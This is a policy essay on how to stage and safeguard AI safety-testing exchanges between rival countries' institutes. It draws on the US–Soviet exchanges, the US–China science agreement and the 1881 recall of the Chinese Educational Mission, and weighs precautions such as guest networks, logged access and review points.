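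Individual cases show that a transfer can have unintended uses many years later, though not how often this happens. The United States helped Iran's civil nuclear programme from 1957 to 1979, when the two countries were allies, and supplied the Tehran Research Reactor. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from material it had irradiated in that reactor, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations. Trained people can also keep their skills after an alliance ends, but they are harder to trace than a reactor.

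These studies justify care over what a course teaches, but they do not show that training usually leads to weapons programmes. The host of an AI exchange can learn something about its partner's aims from what the partner asks for. If a Chinese institute wants its tester to learn how to interpret a failed test, and accepts a public model, it is probably interested in testing. If it keeps asking for the host's unpublished methods of improving models, the host should shorten or end the visit.

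### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

For years American officials played down the risk of nuclear training because even a well-trained specialist could not build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory began an exercise in which a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons tried to design one from unclassified sources. The laboratory concluded that almost everything needed to design and build a plutonium bomb was already in the open literature. The main obstacle was obtaining the material, which trainees could not take home with them.

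Model weights have no such protection. As an illustration, an unreleased model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours (16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second), and the copy would work as well as the original. The thief would still need chips to run it, and would not automatically learn how to train the next model. Even so, a single theft could give away more than years of conversation, so the Corson report's "small percentage" is a poor guide to an AI company's worst case. An employee or a hacker could also steal the weights without a visitor's involvement.

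Much other AI knowledge is already public, including working code and complete models, so visitors have fewer secrets to learn. This was also partly true of nuclear training. Between 1954 and 1968 the United States gave away 87 libraries of unclassified documents, each with about 60,000 items, which is one reason GAO could not isolate the effect of training.

AI developers may also use a new idea much faster than the Soviet armed forces could. The Corson panel was somewhat reassured by the conservatism of Soviet weapons designers and by the secrecy that separated them from other scientists. A researcher at an AI company can try a colleague's suggestion on a model the same week. A small leak about methods could therefore matter sooner than the Cold War experience suggests, especially if it concerns how to train more capable models.

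### Precautions and their costs

A host should keep visitors off every network that holds unreleased model weights, even during short or friendly visits. The other precautions depend on the project and the length of stay. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Precaution | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate premises | Conversations, screens and plans that a visitor might notice by chance | A second workspace, and less chance to watch the host's team |
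| Public or purpose-built models | Unreleased weights and knowledge of what the best models can do | Results may not apply to the host's strongest models |
| No access to internal code | Unpublished training and testing methods | Staff have to prepare clean software |
| Prior review of talks | Unpublished results in slides and papers | Delay, with little protection in the discussion afterwards |
| Logged access | Evidence of which files and systems the visitor used | False alarms and a feeling of being watched |
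| Briefing of hosts | Details that staff might reveal out of politeness or enthusiasm | Staff time, and perhaps excessive caution |

**Separate premises.** A university room with its own network would stop the Beijing tester from overhearing a conversation about an unreleased model. But she also would not see why the London team distrusts a result, which is what she came to learn. She can still learn much of this if the institute sends two of its testers, without the confidential files, to work with her there on the shared project.

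An exchange can use public or purpose-built models. With an open-weight model, each side can inspect everything and repeat the work at home. A host can also train a small model with a deliberate flaw, such as failing whenever a question contains a certain word, and ask the visitor to find it. Because the host knows the answer, it can measure how well the visitor tests. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score does not prove that the visitor could test a frontier model.

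A host can withhold its internal code and let the visitor use public testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, on a clean machine. Someone has to set that up and fix it when it breaks, because the visitor cannot look inside the host's own tools. If the preparation takes six weeks of an engineer's time (an invented figure), that is a lot of work for one three-month visit, but if six visitors use the same set-up, it comes to a week per visitor.

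**Prior review of talks.** The Corson panel's 60-day limit for reviewing manuscripts is too long for talks given during a ten-week fellowship. A reviewer who knows the field could clear slides within two working days if the partners agree beforehand which subjects are off limits. A speaker may still say too much in answer to a question, so somebody from the host should chair the discussion and be ready to move it on. For American hosts, a power to block publication can jeopardise the legal exemption for fundamental research.

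Review can also cause political trouble when it harms only one side's projects. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* recounts that when the IAEA's board cancelled and suspended some technical projects in Iran, several developing countries complained that others were using the programme as a political tool. An exchange should apply the same written rules to talks by British researchers in Beijing and by Chinese researchers in London.

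**Logged access.** A log can reveal patterns that a single file would not, but investigators can easily misread them. Deutch and colleagues found that some intelligence officials considered heavy library use suspicious, a standard that would have made suspects of most American researchers. Suppose 2 visitors out of 200 are collecting secrets, and a warning rule catches both but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag about 22 people, of whom 20 are innocent. The same problem arises whenever few visitors are spies. A warning should therefore lead to a conversation about the visitor's work before anyone makes an accusation. The log also won't record what a visitor remembers.

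Briefing hosts is the cheapest precaution and probably the most neglected. Deutch and colleagues found that American officials and academics had at times made abuse easier by handling visitors poorly, and that some researchers ignored security altogether or failed to file reports that their contracts required. In an hour's briefing, staff should learn what the visitor is there to do, which subjects to avoid and whom to ask when they are unsure. They should also practise declining questions, because people who enjoy explaining their work find that surprisingly hard.

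If the London institute adopts every precaution in full, the tester may learn no more than she could on a video call. A briefing and a guest network are probably enough for a week's work on a public model. A separate workspace, clean software and logs are easier to justify for a three-month stay, because a visitor will hear more once she is a familiar colleague.

### Pressure on participants

The Corson panel thought it safe to assume that almost all Soviet technical visitors to the United States had been briefed on what to look for. Soviet visitors abroad had to report on what they learned, and there was evidence that the quality of their reports could affect whether they travelled again. Even an honest scientist could therefore have strong reasons to collect more than the project required.

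The pressure can come from either government. American participants in the Soviet exchanges also supplied significant intelligence on Soviet military technology, according to Deutch and colleagues. A security officer in Beijing who knows this history has reason to wonder what a British tester reports at home, even if nobody has asked her to report anything.

An organiser can reduce the pressure on participants by giving them access to little that others would demand from them. If the Beijing tester never had access to unreleased models or internal code, she can truthfully say so and point to the access log as evidence. The partners can also agree in advance on a written report that each participant will give to both institutions. The report gives the tester something legitimate to hand to her employer, though it cannot prevent her from being interrogated in private.

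When she returns, her access may still lead Chinese officials to suspect that a foreign service recruited her or that she told the London team too much. China's new exit rules could then stop her from travelling abroad again. A detailed log can help a participant in such a dispute, but a hostile investigator could also misuse it, so it should record systems and files but not private conversations.

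Before the researcher accepts the place, the London institute should tell her what it will record, how long it will keep the record and who may see it. She also needs a named person outside her project whom she can contact if anyone presses her for information, and the right to leave early without explaining why. The institute should not ask her to hide anything from her employer, because that would expose her to the suspicion it is trying to prevent.

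## Setting stages and review points

Longer stays with more access need more precautions, so an organiser can begin with contact that needs few and add time and access later. In a staged programme, each stage has its own size, length, topic, level of access and budget. The stage ends at a review point, a date fixed in advance when the partners decide whether to continue, change or stop the programme, using criteria they wrote down before the stage began.

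### Three stages

The table shows how a British and a Chinese testing institute might do this. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Workshop | Visits | Joint projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 from each side | 10 each way | Three teams of four |
| Length | Two weeks | Three months | One year |
| Place | Singapore | The other side's institute | Both institutes |
| Topic | A shared form for reporting AI incidents | Telling a model's real failure from a badly set-up test | A new test, which both sides run on open-weight models |
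| Access | No institute's network | Guest workspace, public models, clean software | The same, plus the team's own unpublished results |
| Budget | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Review point | One month after the workshop | Two months after the visits | Halfway through, and at the end |
| Continue if | At least 8 from each side attend, and separate teams describe most trial incidents alike | At least 8 each way finish, and each institute can repeat a result from the other | Both institutes can run the test without help |
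| Change if | People came but the topic didn't work | One side's visitors saw less than agreed | One project stalls while the others progress |
| Stop if | Either government refuses to consider permissions for longer visits | A side deliberately breaks the access rules or punishes a participant for taking part | The same, or a reviewer finds the topic no longer safe to share |

Eight out of ten is an arbitrary threshold, but the partners should still set a threshold before the workshop. Without one, if seven people turn up, the organisers will be tempted to decide that seven was enough.

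The main drawback of staging is delay. After the workshop the partners need a month for the review and perhaps six more for visas and exit approvals, so the joint projects might not begin until 18 months after the first meeting. The topic may be out of date by then, so reviewers should also check for that.

Four people could carry out the reviews. Two would be the technical reviewers each side has already named to watch for dangerous results. The other two would be outsiders, one from each country, with no job or money at stake in the programme. The four would agree on the facts, such as who came and what they could use. Each institute and its government would then decide separately whether to continue, because no joint panel can overrule a government.

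At least one of the outside reviewers should doubt that the programme is a good idea. Critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, wanted a bipartisan committee to evaluate all the Soviet exchanges and report to Congress, with advice from Soviet émigré scientists. Such a committee would have been harder to satisfy than the organisers. But it would also have had to complete exhaustive risk assessments before any new scientific exchange, so it could have blocked one by working slowly.

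### What a pilot is worth

If the workshop in the table costs 1 unit, the visits and projects together cost 10. Suppose these later stages have a 30% chance of producing benefits worth 30, and otherwise cause harm of 5, for instance through a leak. These numbers are invented to show when a pilot is worth paying for.

- **No pilot.** Committing to the full programme at once is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 5 − 10 = −4.5. It would be better to do nothing.
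- **A perfect pilot.** If the workshop always reveals whether the later stages would succeed, the partners go ahead only when they would gain 20 (30 − 10). The plan is then worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5.
- **A fallible pilot.** Suppose the workshop passes 80% of good programmes and 30% of bad ones. Going ahead with a bad one loses 15 (5 of harm plus the cost of 10), so the plan is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 15 − 1 = 0.65.

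Bad programmes that pass account for 3.15 of the drop from 5 to 0.65, and the other 1.2 comes from good programmes that fail. With these numbers, stricter criteria that passed just 60% of good programmes but only 10% of bad ones would raise the plan's value to 1.55. The organisers would then have to turn down four good programmes in ten, even after a friendly fortnight in Singapore, which is hard to accept.

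The calculation leaves out any benefit from the workshop itself and treats the visits and the projects as a single purchase. In practice the partners can also stop after the visits, before spending the last $2.8 million, so staging is somewhat more valuable than calculated here.

### Why an easy pilot may reveal little

A pilot is useful only if good and bad programmes perform differently in it. A workshop on a blank reporting form would not reveal the difference, because participants would have access to nothing worth stealing. A partner who meant to collect secrets during later visits would behave impeccably at the workshop so that the programme continued.

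Suppose such a workshop passes 95% of good programmes and 90% of bad ones. A pass then raises the chance that the programme is good from 30% to only 31% (0.285 ÷ 0.915). The later stages need a chance of at least 43% to be worth running (15 ÷ 35). Partners who went ahead because of the pass could expect to lose 4.75, slightly more than if they had skipped the pilot.

Something similar happened under the US–Soviet exchange agreement of 1958. Byrnes (1976), who took part in one of its programmes, described them from the American side in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. Summer courses for language teachers ran with little trouble, and he thought this might be because neither government saw any danger in them. Judging the whole relationship by those courses would have been too optimistic, because in the more sensitive exchange of young researchers, the Soviet ministry in charge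 turned down one American nominee in seven.

Easy pilots catch ordinary mistakes, and it is much better to discover these during a workshop than during a year-long posting. For example, a delegation from Tashkent due to visit Indiana University, in Bloomington, Indiana, spent its dollars on a taxi to Bloomington, Illinois. When it reached the right town, every hotel was full for a football weekend.

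The partners can learn more from each stage if it includes a small part of what will be difficult in the next. During the workshop, each government could process the exit papers and visa of one named person for a three-month visit, and each institute could report an embarrassing fault in one of its own country's public models. A partner that never intended to show visitors its ordinary work would find these tasks harder than sending ten people to Singapore. Later, two visitors from each side could start a month before the other eight.

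The partners should not relax the precautions for the joint projects even if the workshop goes well, because some risks will appear only once there is something worth taking.

### The US–Soviet exchange agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first general exchange agreement, covering science, education and culture, in January 1958. It started small, with a student exchange planned for 20 people in the first year and 30 in the next, according to The Harvard Crimson's *United States Approves Student, Faculty Exchanges*. The State Department's support for the American organisers rose from $10,500 in 1958–59 to about $200,000 a year in the 1960s, according to Byrnes.

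An article for the Russian International Affairs Council praises the 1958 text for naming numbers and institutions where later agreements used diplomatic phrases. A figure of 20 students let each side check within a year whether the other had delivered, which would be impossible with a promise to explore staff exchanges.

The governments renewed the agreement every two years or so until 1973, and the quotas mostly followed politics. They rose by almost 15% in 1962, fell in 1964, 1966 and 1968 as relations worsened over Vietnam and other disputes, and recovered from 1970. The 1968 agreement came more than six months after the start of the period it covered.

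The American universities that ran the main exchange through the Inter-University Committee also changed parts of it based on how they had performed. In 1962, after two years of fruitless ceremonial visits, they dropped the direct pairings between universities, such as Harvard with Leningrad. In the 1964 negotiations they cut the exchange of young researchers from 50 places to 40, because the Soviet ministry had refused too many nominees and confined those it accepted to Moscow and Leningrad. In 1966 they ended an exchange of lecturers. The "change" row in a staged plan is for decisions like these, which alter or end one part of a programme while the others continue.

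The two countries' academies of sciences had a separate series of two-year agreements. They signed the first in July 1959 and agreed to discuss a further period when it expired. They then signed ten more, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). By the mid-1970s, the programme was sending researchers from each country to the other for 167 person-months a year.

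In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton University reviewed the programme for the American academy, using surveys of more than 100 American participants. The panel concluded that the programme had been worthwhile and had brought the United States substantial scientific benefits, but it valued the less tangible benefits even more, such as keeping up with Soviet science. It thought Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, but expected the balance to become more equal. It was not very worried about the loss of sensitive technology, because the work was mostly basic research.

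In the Kaysen review, 18 years after the programme began, the academy judged its own work using evidence from people who had chosen to take part. The panel's objectives for such exchanges ranged from training young scientists to reducing political tension and promoting trade. Almost any exchange would achieve something on a list that long, so the academy could not have used it to decide when to end the programme.

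The general agreement lapsed at the end of 1979 and was not replaced for almost six years. Talks on renewing it had broken down late that year, and the United States ended them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A State Department strategy paper of March 1984, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder, records that academic exchanges continued in smaller numbers. Seven specialised agreements, on subjects such as health and the oceans, were also still in force. An essay for EU Science Diplomacy claims that the exchanges were never interrupted before the Soviet Union dissolved.

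The American academy made its own decision in February 1980 to suspend joint workshops and new projects for six months, after the Soviet government sent the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. It then kept extending the suspension until 1985. It let each scientist decide by conscience whether to make individual visits, which continued as before.

Reviving the general agreement took more than two years. Washington proposed new talks in June 1983 and Moscow accepted in July, but the United States halted the effort again when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Negotiations resumed in August 1984, and the two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in November 1985. In August 1986 they announced 13 further agreements on specific exchanges (Los Angeles Times' *U.S, Soviets OK Cultural Exchanges* (1986)).

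The new agreement was to last six years, in two three-year programmes (text in Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *List of Organizations Involved in Exchange Programs with the Soviet Union*, 1986). Either side could ask for a review, and the governments expected to hold one in most years and at least one in each programme. If they had not agreed on changes by the end of 1988, the old terms would guide the next three years. The academies also moved to longer terms, replacing a two-year pact with a nearly identical five-year one (Mervis, *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*).

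### Who may refuse whom

Under the 1985 agreement, the sending side chose its own candidates and the host decided whether to accept them. An AI exchange could use the same rule. Either side should also be able to refuse a topic, access to its own systems or a move to the next stage. Neither should be able to pick the other's participants or rewrite the other's part of a review. Visits already under way should continue except in emergencies the partners have listed.

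Both superpowers used their right to refuse nominees. From 1958 to 1969, the Soviet side turned down 55 of the 390 young researchers the Americans nominated, or 14%, according to Byrnes. The State Department turned down 47 of 457 Soviet nominees, and American universities could not take another 39, mostly because nobody there could supervise projects such as building railway engines. Together, these 86 make up about 19% of the Soviet nominees, if Byrnes counted nobody twice.

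The refusals show what each government feared. The Americans kept Soviet visitors out of scientific fields related to national security. The Soviet side refused people who wanted to study recent politics or the economy, and told one applicant interested in farm rents to read Khrushchev's speeches carefully instead. An AI exchange would probably have a similar mismatch. An American host might worry most about training methods, and a Chinese host about questions on how a laboratory deals with the government. If both sides list their forbidden subjects before anyone applies, fewer candidates will prepare for a visit they cannot make.

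A review should not treat a lack of refusals as proof of openness. Americans knew which subjects the Soviet authorities disliked, and none applied to study Stalin's purges. Reviewers could ask participants privately which questions they had decided not to raise.

The Soviet case also shows a risk in the earlier suggestion that a host ask for three candidates and test them all. The American organisers were very reluctant to nominate 50 people for 40 places, because the Soviet ministry could then have removed the ones likely to learn the most. The partners should therefore agree on the test and the pass mark first, and let the sending institute choose among those who pass.

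### Equal numbers and equal benefit

Reciprocity can mean that each side sends the same number of people, or that each gains about as much as the other. Equal numbers are easier to check, but one side can still gain much more than the other.

Under the academies' 1959 agreement, each side was to send six researchers on the longest visits, for a total of 32 person-months (National Research Council). The Soviet list of subjects included information theory and metallurgy, and the American list included solar physics and the conditioned reflexes of primates. Each side may have got exactly what it wanted, but the equal totals don't show whether it did.

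The two countries exchanged equal numbers of young researchers, but the Americans got less access to research. Soviet visitors could work in American universities, which did most of their country's research. Most American visitors had to stay in Soviet universities, which concentrated on teaching, while Soviet academic research took place mainly in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences. Of 52 Americans whom the Soviet ministry accepted for 1975–76, it placed one in an Academy institute. Byrnes called the system a primitive form of barter, in which access to a laboratory on one side was traded for access to a library on the other. He was hardly a neutral judge, but his placement figures support his complaint.

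The State Department tried to address a related imbalance in its 1984 paper. Soviet visitors were mostly in the natural sciences, so it proposed that natural scientists make up no more than half of either side's participants. The signed programme's section on higher education has no such limit, only a promise to aim for a mutually acceptable mix.

Suppose ten Chinese AI testers spend three months beside a testing team in London, while ten British testers spend three months in a Beijing office building with no local testers to observe. Each side has received 30 person-months, but that total doesn't show how much either benefited. To judge this, each side could state in advance two or three things it wants, such as working every day with people who run tests, and report at the review point whether it got them. The two sides might then send different numbers of people; Britain, for example,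 might prefer to send four who read Chinese and receive ten.

The Soviet exchanges suggest that a host can match small restrictions without wrecking the programme. In January 1975 the Soviet ministry announced an extra charge of 30 roubles a month for American married couples' rooms. The American organisers said they would deduct the cost from the money for Soviet visitors, and the ministry backed down.

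Responding to the refusal of researchers by refusing an equal number from the other side gave mixed results. In June 1963 the Soviet ministry refused three Americans for reasons the organisers thought untenable, and the organisers refused three Soviet researchers in similar fields in response. Neither side gave way, and all six lost their year abroad. It seems better to match access, money and working conditions, and to raise a refused researcher's case as a complaint at the next review.

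### The US–China science agreement

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979. It provides a framework for dozens of narrower agreements between their government agencies, and the two countries have usually renewed it every five years, according to the South China Morning Post.

Renewal was harder in 2023. American critics complained that China too often failed to respect intellectual property provisions or to share data in return, and even some American supporters wanted a fundamental revision (The Jakarta Post, *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China*, 2024). The two governments extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, to negotiate, but it lapsed on 27 August 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*). On 13 December they signed an amended five-year version,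 retroactive to the day of the lapse (VOA).

The new version covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies (ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*). Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among the excluded subjects, and climate, oceanography and influenza data among those still covered. The State Department said the new text had stronger provisions on researchers' safety, disputes and data sharing. The department also promised closer review of projects across the US government. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* identifies three key changes to the text and attributes them all to the United States.

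The two countries had faced a choice between renewing an agreement that many Americans disliked and losing it. Sixteen months after the original deadline, they had a third option, an agreement that covered fewer subjects on stricter terms. That is a reasonable outcome for a review, though the short extensions ran out too early and left a gap of three and a half months.

With AI left out, an exchange of AI researchers would need its own agreement. An organiser could check whether China now shares influenza data as promised, but that would be another easy pilot, because a country might readily share such data and still refuse anyone access to its model tests.

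Judgements about who benefits also go out of date, which is a reason to renew terms instead of fixing them for decades. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) suggests that the agreement probably favoured China in the past, but the United States can now gain from it because China leads in various fields. In May 2026 ECNS, a Chinese state news service, described the narrower framework as continuing. The current term runs until August 2029.

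### Does a review point invite people to quit?

Some supporters of exchange would rather have no review points, because each one gives opponents a chance to end the programme. They can cite 1979, when the United States stopped negotiating and let the exchange agreement expire, without having to cancel it.

Each added review increases the risk that a good programme will be ended for unrelated political reasons. If that risk were 10% per review (an invented figure), the programme would have an 81% chance of surviving two reviews and a 53% chance of surviving six. One review between stages is therefore better than one every few weeks.

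Governments can end a programme even if it has no review points, and they may do so at a worse time. If one side stops the three-month visits halfway through, 20 people go home with six weeks of work and perhaps no usable result. If it waits for the review, the visitors will have finished their work, and both institutes keep what they learned. An official under pressure to act may also find it easier to say that a decision is due in two months than to defend a programme with no end date.

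The Cold War record partly supports this reply. The American universities cut or ended weak parts of their exchange while the rest continued. The academy suspended workshops in 1980, in the middle of a two-year agreement, which disrupted plans in physics, science policy and psychology. The suspension was meant to last six months but lasted five years. By then, according to the National Research Council, the academy's contacts in Moscow had declined so much that it had no realistic hope of getting Soviet colleagues to help persecuted scientists. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the academy was responding to Sakharov's exile, a far graver matter than a disappointing exchange of lecturers.

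The exchange should move to the next stage only if both sides agree, but continue at its current stage by default. The *Cultural Agreement Between the United States and China* (1979) was to renew automatically every five years unless one government gave six months' notice. Under a similar rule, a missed meeting or a late reply would leave the AI exchange at its present size and level of access instead of ending it.

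Separate expiry dates also help. When the general US–Soviet agreement lapsed, the specialised ones stayed in force because each had its own term. An organiser could sign one agreement for the workshops and another for the visits, and schedule both renewals away from summits and elections.

The funder should set aside the money for a whole stage before it begins. American evaluations of the Soviet programmes found that erratic funding had made them less effective. Budget cuts at the US National Science Foundation, which paid for the academies' exchange, reduced it from 167 person-months a year each way to 50 by the early 1980s. If the money for the visits has already been set aside, a budget cut could prevent the joint projects from starting, but it would not send anyone home early.

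## Preparing for recall and cancellation

Setting money aside in advance protects participants from a budget cut, but not from an order to come home. In 1881 the Chinese government recalled about 100 students of the Chinese Educational Mission from the United States, six years before the first of them were due to finish. The recall shows how a sending side can lose interest in its own programme. Cancellation by a host or a funder usually happens faster and calls for somewhat different precautions.

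### A fifteen-year plan for 120 boys

The Mission was the idea of Yung Wing, who in 1854 became the first Chinese graduate of Yale. He won over two powerful provincial governors, Zeng Guofan and Li Hongzhang, who wanted Western weapons and engineering to defend an otherwise unchanged Confucian state. In August 1871 they asked the throne to send 120 boys to study in the United States for 15 years each, with 30 leaving each year for four years. The budget was 1.2 million taels of silver, or about $1.6 million, over 20 years. The money was to come from customs revenue, according to *Stepping Forth into the World* (Rhoads 2011). The throne approved the plan that September. Zeng died the following March, before any boys had sailed.

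The four groups left between 1872 and 1875. The rules set an age range of 12 to 16 by Chinese reckoning, which usually adds a year to the Western age, but 25 of the boys who went were younger. Few of the students knew any English. They lived with host families across Connecticut and western Massachusetts, usually no more than four to a town, and went to the Mission's headquarters in Hartford every three months for extra Chinese lessons.

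The programme bound the students far more tightly than it bound the government. Students could not leave early, stay longer or take foreign citizenship. Zhan Tianyou's father promised in writing that his son would accept whatever post the government gave him, and released the government from liability if the boy fell ill or died. The terms Rhoads describes did not oblige the government to let anyone finish.

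Yung Wing foresaw that the Chinese government might end the Mission. In 1874 he got permission to build a headquarters in Hartford for $75,000, nearly as much as the Mission's annual budget. *China's First Hundred* (LaFargue, 1942) quotes him as wanting the Mission "as deeply rooted in the United States as possible" so that the government could not easily back out. It backed out anyway seven years later. A government can sell an expensive building, so owning one gives it no reason to keep students abroad.

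### Quarrels in Hartford and a refusal in Washington

Yung Wing supervised the boys with Chen Lanbin, a traditional scholar who had never been abroad. The two men argued over the boys' clothes, holiday expenses, sports and church attendance. Yung Wing was a Christian and an American citizen, and in 1875 he married a woman from Connecticut, which deepened the suspicions of conservative officials in Beijing.

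Later that year the government appointed both men as ministers to Washington. Yung Wing asked to stay with the students instead. He kept general charge of them and also held a junior diplomatic post, but from 1878 most of his work was at the legation. A new commissioner, Wu Zideng, took over in Hartford and began complaining to officials in China that the students played more than they studied, ignored their Chinese teachers, were turning Christian and would be useless to the country. When Li asked about this, Yung Wing replied that Wu belonged in an asylum, and neither man gave Li any independent evidence.

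Li had also hoped that some students would train at West Point and Annapolis, the American military and naval academies. An 1868 treaty gave Chinese subjects the same access to government schools as citizens of the most favoured nation. But the State Department answered that there was no room for Chinese students, according to *End of the Educational Mission*, a chapter of Yung Wing's memoir. In LaFargue's version, Li learned from the American minister in Beijing that admission would require a special act of Congress, which was unlikely to pass. In both accounts, Li did not get the American military training he wanted. Britain, France and Germany were willing to provide military training.

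Hostility to Chinese immigrants was rising at the same time. About 105,000 Chinese people lived in the United States in 1880, up from 63,000 ten years earlier, and politicians campaigned to expel them or keep others out. Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1882, the year after the recall, so the act cannot have caused the recall. But the campaign behind the act gave the Mission's enemies an argument, because it was awkward to defend sending China's brightest boys to a country that was insulting Chinese immigrants.

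### The recall of 1881

The Mission nearly survived. In December 1880 Joseph Twichell, a Hartford clergyman, and his friend Mark Twain persuaded former president Ulysses Grant to write to Li on its behalf. By 10 March 1881 Yung Wing had instructions to continue for the time being.

On 30 March, Li wrote to the foreign ministry in Beijing. He said that boys sent abroad so young were bound to pick up Western habits, that Yung Wing had ignored his warnings about their Chinese lessons, and that the Mission was expensive. He also worried that an abrupt end would make a bad impression in America, but he left the decision to the ministry, which ordered the recall on 8 June. By Yung Wing's account, the government consulted Li, Chen and Wu but not him.

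At that point 43 students were in college, 20 of them at Yale. LaFargue's count of more than 60 includes technical schools. Three had already graduated. Noah Porter, the president of Yale, wrote a protest on behalf of the students' teachers and guardians. He complained that Beijing had given no formal notice, made no inquiry and judged the results before anyone could have finished. He added that the Chinese commissioners had not accepted some invitations to visit the schools, and proposed that a committee of eminent Chinese citizens examine the accusations. The Mission had never had a fixed date or agreed criteria for such an examination.

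### Weighing the explanations

Yung Wing blamed Wu and Chen, but he is a partisan witness and gets some details wrong. He dates Wu's arrival to 1876 and describes slander that continued from year to year. LaFargue dates the arrival to 1878, and *Returning to the Middle Kingdom* (2014) also rejects 1876, so any slander by Wu could have lasted three years at most.

There was some truth in Wu's complaints. A recalled student from Phillips Exeter Academy wrote that the Chinese considered "denationalization" a great crime and that this was the chief reason for the recall (letter quoted in *Exeter and the Chinese Educational Mission* (2011)). But Rhoads shows that the students changed less than their critics claimed. Many converted to Christianity, but only one formally joined a church. Only two cut off the queue, the long plait that signified loyalty to the dynasty. All but two obeyed the order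 to go home, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had rejected China.

Cost is a weaker explanation. The Mission's annual budget was a tenth of one naval shipyard's operating budget. LaFargue suspects that officials also resented Yung Wing's honest bookkeeping, which left them nothing to skim, but gives little evidence.

The most useful clue is Li's change of position. LaFargue writes in his introduction that a political swing displaced the Mission's sponsors, yet by his own account Li dominated Chinese politics until 1895. Li kept his power but stopped using it for the Mission. The refusal of places at the academies probably did the most to change his mind, because it removed the benefit he cared about. His opponents could then point to the boys' American habits, and he had little reason to argue.

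Li gave a different account in the autumn of 1881, when Yung Wing visited him in Tianjin. He asked why Yung Wing had let the students leave, and said that at heart he had wanted them to stay. Yung Wing recounts this in his memoir's next chapter, *Journey to Peking and Death of My Wife*. If the conversation took place as Yung Wing remembered it, Li was probably shifting the blame for a decision that already looked like a mistake. But one of Li's letters, cited in *Returning to the Middle Kingdom*, has a title that translates as "On Recalling Some Overseas Students while Letting Others Stay", so he had at least considered a compromise.

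### What the students did with half an education

Many of the students expected a welcome in Shanghai. Instead, porters wheeled them on barrows through jeering crowds, and guards then held them for four days in a building that one student, Huang Kaijia, compared to a Turkish prison. The government sent them to telegraph and naval schools, coal mines and official offices, often without regard to what they had studied. According to LaFargue, most were paid four taels a month at first, little more than a labourer earned.

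Rhoads thinks historians have exaggerated the mistreatment. Apart from the episode in Shanghai, the students travelled home first class, and they received the same official ranks as ordinary bureaucrats. He and LaFargue are partly describing different things, since a student could hold a respectable rank and still be paid very little.

Their training became much more valuable after China's defeat by Japan in 1895 and the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, when the government finally wanted people who understood the West. Zhan Tianyou built the first railway constructed entirely by Chinese engineers. Tang Shaoyi became the first prime minister of the Republic of China, and Liang Cheng became minister to Washington. Seven others had already died fighting France or Japan.

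LaFargue believed that another five years would have made the students far more useful, since many had only enough training to work as skilled artisans. Rhoads doubts that it would have made much difference, because the three who had graduated got the same kind of work as everyone else. Three people is a very small sample, and one of them was Zhan, the most celebrated engineer of the group. The comparison supports Rhoads on the students' first jobs, but it is weak evidence of what more of them might have achieved 20 years later if they had stayed longer. *Returning to the Middle Kingdom* is more sceptical about the Mission's influence, and argues that the state either marginalised or absorbed the returnees.

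### The chance of finishing

Suppose a programme has the same chance, h, of being ended each year. The chance of completing a stay of L years is then (1 − h)^L. If h is 0.2, that chance is 80% for one year, 51% for three years and 3.5% for fifteen. A fifteen-year stay has an even chance of being completed only if the yearly risk is about 4.5% or lower, which is very optimistic for two rival countries.

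These figures apply to a group as a whole, because one order usually sends everybody home. If the chance of finishing is 51%, a group of 20 will probably either all finish or all go home early, rather than split about evenly. An organiser cannot make up for this risk by inviting more people at once.

In reality the risk jumps when a patron dies, an election approaches or a spy scandal breaks. In the Mission's case the risk also grew with the length of the stay, because each extra year made the boys more American and the complaints more plausible.

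Uncertainty about the risk has the opposite effect. If half of all programmes face a yearly risk of 5% and the other half 35%, the average is still 20%, but a randomly chosen programme has a 23% chance of lasting fifteen years, not 3.5%, because many of the safer ones survive. A programme that has lasted several years is therefore probably one of the safer ones. The Mission, however, had lasted nine years before its recall.

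The formula is also too harsh because it counts every unfinished stay as a total loss. At a yearly risk of 20% and with no chance of a restart, one fifteen-year stay and fifteen consecutive one-year stays both deliver an average of about 3.9 full years of training (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁵). The one-year stays deliver all of this training in completed visits, but most of the training from the fifteen-year plan comes from stays that are cut off, so the formula counts it as lost.

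The advantage of short stays therefore depends on how much of a programme's value comes only at the end. A medical student who leaves a year early cannot practise, whereas a language student keeps most of what she has learned. The Mission's boys had completed six to nine of their fifteen years when they were recalled. They spoke fluent English, and one soon taught it at the telegraph school in Tianjin.

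The formula also leaves out the working time lost when a long stay is split into short ones. If visitors spend the first month of each stay settling in, four three-month visits provide eight productive months, while a one-year stay provides eleven. That loss is worth accepting when the risk of interruption is high, but it may not be among close allies.

### Who could end other programmes

In 1873, Japan's government also recalled students from the United States because it objected to the cost and the poor quality of their academic work. It let only those with private money stay. According to Rhoads, it then changed the programme and restarted it.

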